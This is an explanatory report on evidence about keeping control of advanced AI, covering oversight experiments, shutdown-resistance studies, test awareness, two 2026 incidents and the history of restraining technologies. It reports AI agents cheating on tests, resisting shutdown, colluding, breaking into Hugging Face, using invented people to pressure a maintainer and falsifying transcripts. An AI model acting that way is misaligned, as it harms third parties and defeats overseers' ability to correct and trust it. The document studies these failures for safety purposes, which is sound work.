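The students nearly always did better than their teachers. The large model already gained many abilities in its original training, so the labels mainly have to show it which task people want done. But the gain varied by task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when the teacher was nearly as strong as the student, and almost nothing when the teacher was very weak. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, recovering about 10% of the gap. This result is worrying because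 companies use such predictions to train their chatbots.

Burns and colleagues found partial remedies. One was to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. This raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest teacher supervised the strongest student. Another was to train a chain of models, each labelling examples for a somewhat larger one, which is a small version of the plan to let AI align AI. This helped with chess, helped slightly with language questions and did not help with chatbot preferences.

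When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy rose at first and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes, sometimes before it had seen every example once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that the teacher's quality limits the result and that training has to stop before the student fits the teacher's labels too closely. Burns and colleagues could find the best stopping point by checking the correct answers, but they point out that this would be cheating in a real application.

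They also give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. A superhuman model trained on human writing would be very good at predicting what people think, so it might learn to give the answers its supervisors expect, right or wrong. And today's models have been trained on human-level answers to many of the test questions, whereas there are no superhuman answers to train a future model on. The confidence remedy is also risky because it strengthens the student's judgement against the teacher's, which helps if the student understands what the teacher meant but does harm if it has acquired a different aim.

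### Oversight as a contest

The students in these experiments were not working against their teachers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the harder case with four games in which one model played an overseer and another tried to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten games out of eleven. They gave each model one score as overseer and another as opponent, then compared both with its general ability, measured by ratings from a public website where people vote on chatbot answers.

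They used the trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability, allowing intermediate models to help where that improved the odds.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
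| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

Despite these low figures, greater general ability improved a model more as an overseer than as an opponent in every game except Backdoor Code. In that game, more capable opponents won more often because more of their altered programs worked, not because they hid flaws better. If this pattern holds, people could choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer.

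Engels and colleagues used the ratings to work out when a chain of overseers would help. Suppose each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and an overseer has a 600-point advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability. If it directly checks a system 800 points above it in general ability, it succeeds 24% of the time. If the gap is divided into four steps of 200 points, each check succeeds 91% of the time, and all four succeed 68% of the time. But if the opponent has a 100-point advantage at equal ability, adding steps lowers the chance of success. Against a system 400 points above the overseer, a direct check succeeds 5% of the time, and a chain of two succeeds 2% of the time.

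Small risks of failure add up, so it also matters how often a new system needs checking. If each check carries a 1% chance of permanent failure, the chance of still having control falls to 50% after 69 years with one check a year, but after only 16 months with one a week.

These percentages are not forecasts for a real superintelligence. The researchers told the models to deceive, and the "escape" took place in a story that another model narrated. The calculation for a chain also multiplies separate results as if they were independent, although real overseers might share blind spots. It also assumes that skill at deception and detection keeps rising with general ability. Extra intelligence doesn't help at noughts and crosses once both players play perfectly, and some kinds of deception or detection may have a similar ceiling. We don't know which of the two would reach its ceiling first.

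### Letting machines do the research

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues on an Anthropic programme gave the problem from the OpenAI experiment to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, tested them and shared their findings. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chatbot preferences. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

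The agents worked for about 800 hours in total, longer than the humans, and could have their predictions scored against the correct answers as often as they liked. The unlimited scoring let them select methods that happened to suit the test, so Wen and colleagues tried two methods on new subjects. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, while the other failed on programming. A third method brought no clear improvement when they tried it on a much larger Anthropic model, though they suspect they had not adapted it well.

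Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the mathematics test, for example, they could label answers without learning anything from the weak teacher, because the most common answer to a question was usually correct. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when they closed one, the agents often found another.

Weak-to-strong training is only one part of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents searched the literature, devised training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents could not train the small model on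 a stronger model's answers. A method failed if it made the small model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

A method's score on each test was the share of the distance to a perfect result that it covered. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. A method that scores 50% on two tests and zero on a third averages 33%, but its geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore had to improve on every test of a failure to get a combined score above zero.

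The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in two comparison runs on flattery, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who covered seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and equipment, might have done better. The experiment is stronger evidence that agents can produce and test useful methods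 cheaply than it is that their ideas are better than people's.

In one part of the study, which comes close to the situation people would face, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the stronger model scored 65% on an automated test of its behaviour, while the fully trained version that Anthropic released scored 72%. A weaker system can therefore improve a stronger one's behaviour, at least when the gap is small and a test can measure the faults. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody checked whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.

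The study appeared on Anthropic's research blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's own title is narrower, with "well-characterized" in place of "reliably". It describes the evidence better, because the agents worked on faults that people had already identified and knew how to score. The agents would have no score to improve if a fault had no test.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research involves vague tasks on which people find it hard to judge the work. Automated researchers could therefore produce a convincing safety case with a serious mistake in it, even if nobody was trying to deceive anyone. People would then release the next system in the false belief that it was aligned, which is worse than knowing that they had failed.

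Chen and colleagues searched for deliberate cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the methods they reported came from a detected cheat. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed suspected cases, so the review could also have missed an error that the agents didn't recognise.

### Whether models stop when told

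Finding a fault helps only if people can then correct or stop the machine. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, tested whether AI models would allow themselves to be shut down in a simulated computer environment. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

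Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated a version of the test and attributed the model's resistance to its instructions. The model was asked to solve a series of mathematics problems, which a shutdown partway through would stop it from finishing. When the instructions didn't mention a shutdown beforehand, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7% of runs. Telling the model in advance to comply raised this to 84%. When the instructions stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions had reduced resistance without ending it.

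The results are evidence against an urge to survive, but they fit Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument quite well, since the resistance disappeared when the task was finished. The remaining dispute is whether a machine told once that shutdown comes first would apply this everywhere. If it would, much of the danger goes away. Otherwise, people will have to foresee every way a machine might protect its task and write a separate instruction for each.

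One simple test can't settle this, because the result might depend on its wording. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) varied both the task and the wording. It inserted a request to stop at different points in recordings of AI agents doing programming work, then tracked what each of seven current models did next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their authorised operator. The 63,000 tests covered two standard sets of programming tasks and a set of real sessions between developers and AI agents.

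Most models nearly always stopped, but none complied every time. The overall failure rates were 0.8% and 3.6% on the two standard sets and 1.4% on the real sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on one of the standard sets. In the real sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine.

Some of the reasons the models gave were about the task. A model told to stop because its budget was running out wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In other cases, models suspected the request was false. About half of the failures on one of the standard sets came with no explanation. Even when a model states a reason, it may not be the real cause.

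The instructions listed postponing and refusing among the possible replies, so a model might have thought both were permitted. In the real sessions, almost a fifth of the failures came from models that agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. On the standard tasks, though, most failing models issued their next programming command, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and resistance usually rose. On one set of tasks, the failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. Some of this caution was useful, because an agent that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage. When the researchers planted false shutdown requests in files that the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. A low rate of resistance is therefore reassuring only if the agent can tell who is giving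 the order. This resembles the off-switch game, where deferring is worthwhile only if the person's decision is a good guide.

### Models that recognise a test

All these results are harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from those of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

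*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025) showed that a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose. Across 26 kinds of test, covert actions fell from 13% of runs to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this belief and more common when they weakened it. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

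Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini sometimes reasoned that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle it was supposed to get around. This happened in a third of the runs where it had no advance warning and didn't comply at once. If it had taken the shutdown seriously, it might have behaved better. So researchers can't simply apply a fixed correction to results from tests that a model has recognised.

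A better response is to make tests resemble ordinary work. Biyani and colleagues asked outside judges how recognisable their tests were as tests, and the judges found those built from real developer sessions significantly less recognisable than those built from standard tasks. These judgements are only indirect evidence of whether the seven models recognised the tests. When Chen and colleagues trained the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that made the model more likely to notice that it was in a test, because the method might have improved the score without improving the model.

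### How far the results reach

Even tests that no model could recognise would cover only some of the situations a model will meet. The shutdown study gave each model 9,000 requests. If a model had passed every one, and the tests had been independent, its true failure rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 3,000. At that rate, an agent that millions of people use would fail regularly. The real uncertainty is larger because the requests came from only 150 tasks and sessions, all of them programming work. A superintelligence would also have abilities that no present model has, and a test can't measure whether a system would use an ability it lacks.

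A method that can't cope with a small gap between overseer and system is unlikely to cope with a large one. Wen and colleagues found an exception, in which some methods failed mainly because the models were too small to use them, and might work on more capable ones. Successes are harder to extrapolate to larger gaps, because every success described here depended on somebody having the correct answers, or at least a trusted test. People overseeing a machine far more capable than themselves might have neither.

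The results apply most directly to the next system, if it is only slightly more capable than the one overseeing it. People could then measure how well oversight works across that gap in capability before allowing a larger one.

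## Observation: what advanced AI has done in real use

AI companies are already using agents on a large scale without waiting for such measurements. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and in July OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of tests. Nobody set up this activity to find out whether people can keep control of AI, so it is less artificial than an experiment. But outsiders mostly learn about it only when a company decides to tell them.

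### Everyday use

Most use of AI is undramatic. *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises Anthropic's study of 207,000 sessions in which researchers used its model Claude in August and September 2026. The table compares how researchers divide their working time with what they ask Claude to do.

| Task | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions |
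|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% |
| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

This looks like what Narayanan and Kapoor call normal technology, a tool that people fit into work they still direct. But the number of sessions is a crude measure, since a good hypothesis might take one session and a messy dataset might take twenty.

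Adoption is also uneven across fields. Researchers in medicine and the laboratory sciences use Claude relatively little. Those in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but account for 15.2% of the research sessions on Claude Code, the version for programmers. As Alexander and colleagues argued, adoption can therefore be slow in hospitals and laboratories but very fast in AI research, the one field where the feedback loop would run.

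### How much AI research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude was doing. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, and it at least collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

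"Leads" is too strong a word for this, because a person still gives the instruction. The rise may also look steeper than the underlying change. If Claude went from completing 45% of each of many tasks to completing 55%, all of those tasks would move from "large parts" to "most", and the index would rise sharply although Claude did only slightly more of each.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges having no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Anthropic's earlier evidence was weaker still. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR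 objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out an experiment someone else has specified, but is still much worse at choosing goals. Anthropic compares this with a career, in which new employees fix the faults they are given, more experienced ones work out their own approach to a problem, and the most senior decide which problems deserve attention. A system would need to be able to choose problems in this way to design its own successor without help.

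OpenAI made a comparable claim the same month. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it now had an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the intern and still set the research priorities. The word "intern" seems about right. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff, note that GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

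### Whether research has become faster

A laboratory could hand over a quarter of its work to AI and hardly speed up if the remaining work limits how fast it can go. This is one reason *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how automation affects progress and oversight, as well as how much work is automated.

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how AI use affected progress at Anthropic, interviewing staff and examining the test scores of unreleased models. Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Argentine newspaper Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.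 METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but considered that share highly uncertain too. Growth in computing power did not explain the change.

These figures are the best evidence so far that the feedback loop is having an effect, but they are much weaker evidence of a runaway. Comparing two periods can't show whether the pace rose once or will keep rising, although METR thinks it could rise further by default.

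In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. This may be consistent with METR's figure, because if AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job is only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR warned that its measurements could exaggerate the improvement because they used tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. Readers cannot examine these problems because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details would show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown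 University, describes the wider evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, and concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, a figure that bears on whether safety research is keeping up. Among the work that AI itself drove, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Still, the plan to have AI speed up alignment research along with everything else depends on people assigning AI to that work.

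### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known loss of control over AI agents happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. They reported their findings separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

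OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without the internet. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Some reached the internet, and about 700 took part in the attack.

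The agents did all this to get a good score. Most had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they thought the scoring program would also check how they had got it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions to copy. Either way, they gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

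OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted. Agents with different tasks also divided up the work, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that others could learn from the result. This cooperation is harder to derive from Omohundro's or Bostrom's argument, since each starts with a single machine and its goal. Good's 1962 scenario, in which two machines decide to join forces, anticipated it better.

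Some agents judged the attack unethical and left, while others recognised that it was probably unauthorised and carried on. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as authorisation. Having some scruples evidently did not mean that an agent would report the problem. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, the outside researchers' search found only three to six cases in which an agent even briefly considered alerting humans to the hacking.

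### What went wrong, and who noticed

OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards to learn what the models could do without them. It already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that models can become over a hundred times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

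These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The results show how well a monitor works when its makers know what to look for, and the next incident may be different.

The test and the training contributed too. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. During one of the training runs that produced the main model, elaborate cheating became more common, and the training process rewarded this cheating.

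OpenAI had several chances to step in, according to the technical report it published with its account. On 12 May an agent left the first message for other agents. Later that month an OpenAI team saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July.

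Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, after its agents had moved on to the company's internal systems. By the next day, OpenAI had connected the two events. It stopped the tests, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models. But on 29 July it found one more copy running. It later paused some of its other training.

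People regained control, and the damage was limited. The agents took some internal data and four private collections of code from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customers were unaffected. But the company responsible noticed the intrusion eight days after it began, three days after Hugging Face had announced it. Wiener feared that machines would act too fast for their overseers to respond. Here the overseers had two months of warnings, and their main difficulty was recognising what the warnings meant.

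### The British tests

On 28 July, less than two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents it was testing had been targeting real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a simulated hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

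In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a project maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because it didn't think it needed to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as solvable only by going beyond its limits. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed.

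The agents may also have thought the real people were part of the exercise, though AISI's evidence on this is mixed. If they did, the incident is weaker evidence that they are willing to deceive people. But a machine that mistakes a real person for a fictional one can still harm that person.

AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alarm. But the agents had been active since 25 July, and the alarm came from general network monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch the test while it ran. None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The institute admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

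### Failures that people caught

People stopped the agents in both incidents, which someone could cite as evidence that the threshold is harmless. The agents were also working under unusual conditions, with safeguards off and some tasks that were impossible or badly described. An ordinary user's assistant is much less likely to behave like this, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. But a laboratory normally tests its most capable new model internally before the public safeguards are in place. If a model ever becomes too capable to contain, its makers may well discover this during such a test.

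A record of caught failures also can't show how many went unnoticed. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. AISI is now checking its past tests for behaviour it may have missed. The evidence itself may be unreliable, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Wijk and colleagues also left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, because there was far too much material for three people to read.

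Routine oversight has the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic passes every action by its internal agents through an automatic monitor before the agent carries it out. In August the monitor checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand. People see about 50 of those, or roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. The low rate of blocking could mean that the agents nearly always behave well, or that the monitor misses much of what they do wrong. To find out which, Anthropic would have to plant known bad actions among the real ones and count how many the monitor caught.

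A far more capable system might not make the mistakes that gave these agents away. They wrote out their plans to deceive in plain words, crashed a service that people were using, and submitted code that a careful person could see was suspicious. But a more capable system would not necessarily be more dangerous. It might have realised that the task was impossible and reported it, which OpenAI is now training its models to do. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers, still wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. If incidents become rarer, it could mean that the models have stopped misbehaving or that they have become better at hiding it, and people will need to find out which.

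## Historical and political evidence: whether development can be slowed or steered

Finding out takes time, and a company that stops to investigate its own model may fall behind one that doesn't. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, considered this pressure decisive. He wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world understands the danger and is terrified of it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

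1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. These advantages are so attractive that somebody will always pursue them, however frightening the result might be.
3. A ban stops only the people who obey it, so it "merely assures that someone else will get them first".
4. So if the singularity is possible, nobody can prevent it.

Vinge made a claim about how people behave when a technology is both tempting and dangerous. He gave no historical examples, but people have faced such technologies before.

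### Valuable technologies that people left alone

The second premise is too strong. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that seem to have advanced much more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and the genetic modification of humans. In one of her examples, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

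Even without opposition, people can be slow to take up something valuable. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, yet nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which somebody gave up a large benefit because of harm that would mostly have fallen on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for three that the group has investigated:

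- Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up even the experiments that would have to come first.
- Nuclear power would have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and saved 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, in countries that turned against it. Local protests there grew into national movements.
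- Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine could have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ethics boards were reluctant to approve them.

These cases show that people sometimes resist a large incentive, but not how often, because AI Impacts searched for examples of resistance. The incentives also differ from those in AI. Most of the benefit of a cooler climate would go to people who hadn't paid for it, whereas an AI company can sell what it builds.

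In one respect, superintelligence should be easier to resist, because a catastrophe would harm its makers too. Grace points out that there is no economic reason to build a machine that would probably destroy its builder. This casts doubt on Vinge's first premise, that every advance benefits its owner. But people might still build such a machine by mistake, or because they think the danger is small.

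### Four attempts at restraint

A ban may merely hand a technology to somebody else, depending on who can break the ban and who would notice. Scientists and governments have tried to hold back several dangerous technologies, with mixed results.

| Case | What people held back | How long it lasted | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar conference | Risky experiments with combined DNA | A pause of seven months, then rules that soon loosened | Funders and colleagues knew who was doing what |
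| Human reproductive cloning | The birth of cloned people | Since 1997, with no confirmed exception | No international inspections |
| Nuclear treaties | Tests above ground, and the spread of weapons to more countries | Since 1963 and 1970, with exceptions | Sensors detect explosions, and inspectors track nuclear material |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Making and storing biological weapons | Since 1975, but the Soviet Union broke it until about 1992 | No inspections |

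In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether they might produce a dangerous microbe. At the Asilomar conference in California the following February, scientists replaced the pause with precautions matched to each experiment's risk, but still ruled out the most hazardous experiments. The US government made similar rules a condition of research funding in 1976 and began relaxing them within three years. By 1982, regulators had approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

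Asilomar therefore delayed the technology only slightly, but made it safer while people learned about the risks. The scientists were a fairly small group who largely depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed then. AI companies have rivals and investors, with billions of dollars already committed, and no single funder can make them all follow a rule.

Cloning is a better example of prevention. After researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of people. The United States has no federal ban, yet nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned child anywhere. Grace makes a similar point about the genetic modification of humans, which countries have mostly avoided without any explicit agreement. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him. But trying to clone a person would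 have been dangerous as well as unpopular, since Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. A cloned child also gives a country no advantage over its rivals, while superintelligence might give it a very large one.

Countries had a stronger incentive to build nuclear weapons, yet only nine have them now. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Non-proliferation works partly because enriching uranium requires large, specialised plants that inspectors can monitor. But inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty also let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, whereas an agreement on superintelligence would have to restrain the leaders in AI, who have the most to lose by stopping.

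The 1963 nuclear test ban illustrates how limits on a technology depend on whether other countries can detect violations. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to distinguish them from earthquakes. The two superpowers then carried out most of their tests underground. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it didn't stop them from developing better weapons.

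The Biological Weapons Convention comes closest to what Vinge expected. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 while secretly expanding its programme. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors defected in 1989. The purpose of a secret AI project would be at least as hard to identify, since the same chips can run a chatbot or train a dangerous model.

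Even so, most countries still did not build biological weapons, so the Soviet violation didn't make the convention useless. Cheating also didn't give the Soviet Union control over the countries that obeyed. People who fear a rapid intelligence explosion think that one successful violation of an AI agreement could give the violator that kind of control.

### When it pays to race

Grace reports Scott Alexander's objection that people who campaign for slower AI will mostly slow the United States and its more careful companies, leaving the reckless ones ahead. This is Vinge's argument applied to the present.

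A simple example shows when this is right. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race for superintelligence. If nothing goes wrong, each gets a payoff of 5 when both race or both hold back. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is the situation Vinge had in mind.

Now suppose that if either or both countries race, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −100 to each. The table gives the average result for one country.

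| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −10 |
| Race | −1 | −5.5 |

Each country now does best by doing whatever the other does. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start racing, provided each can tell what the other is doing. If they can't tell, either might race out of fear that the other will, even though both would prefer that neither did.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an agreement requires countries both to be able to check on each other and to agree that the danger is serious. A country that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% expects a payoff of 7.8 from racing alone, so it would break the agreement even with perfect information about its rival. With these values, it would hold back only if it put the chance above about 4.5%.

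### What the AI companies have done

The first prominent attempt to stop the race failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped to found, published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Russell. None of the leading companies announced a pause, and no government forced them to. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

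In October 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The US government has shown little interest in such restrictions. In September 2026 President Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

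Anthropic had voluntarily promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy essentially adopts Vinge's third premise, since Anthropic sees little point in stopping if a rival is about to build the same thing.

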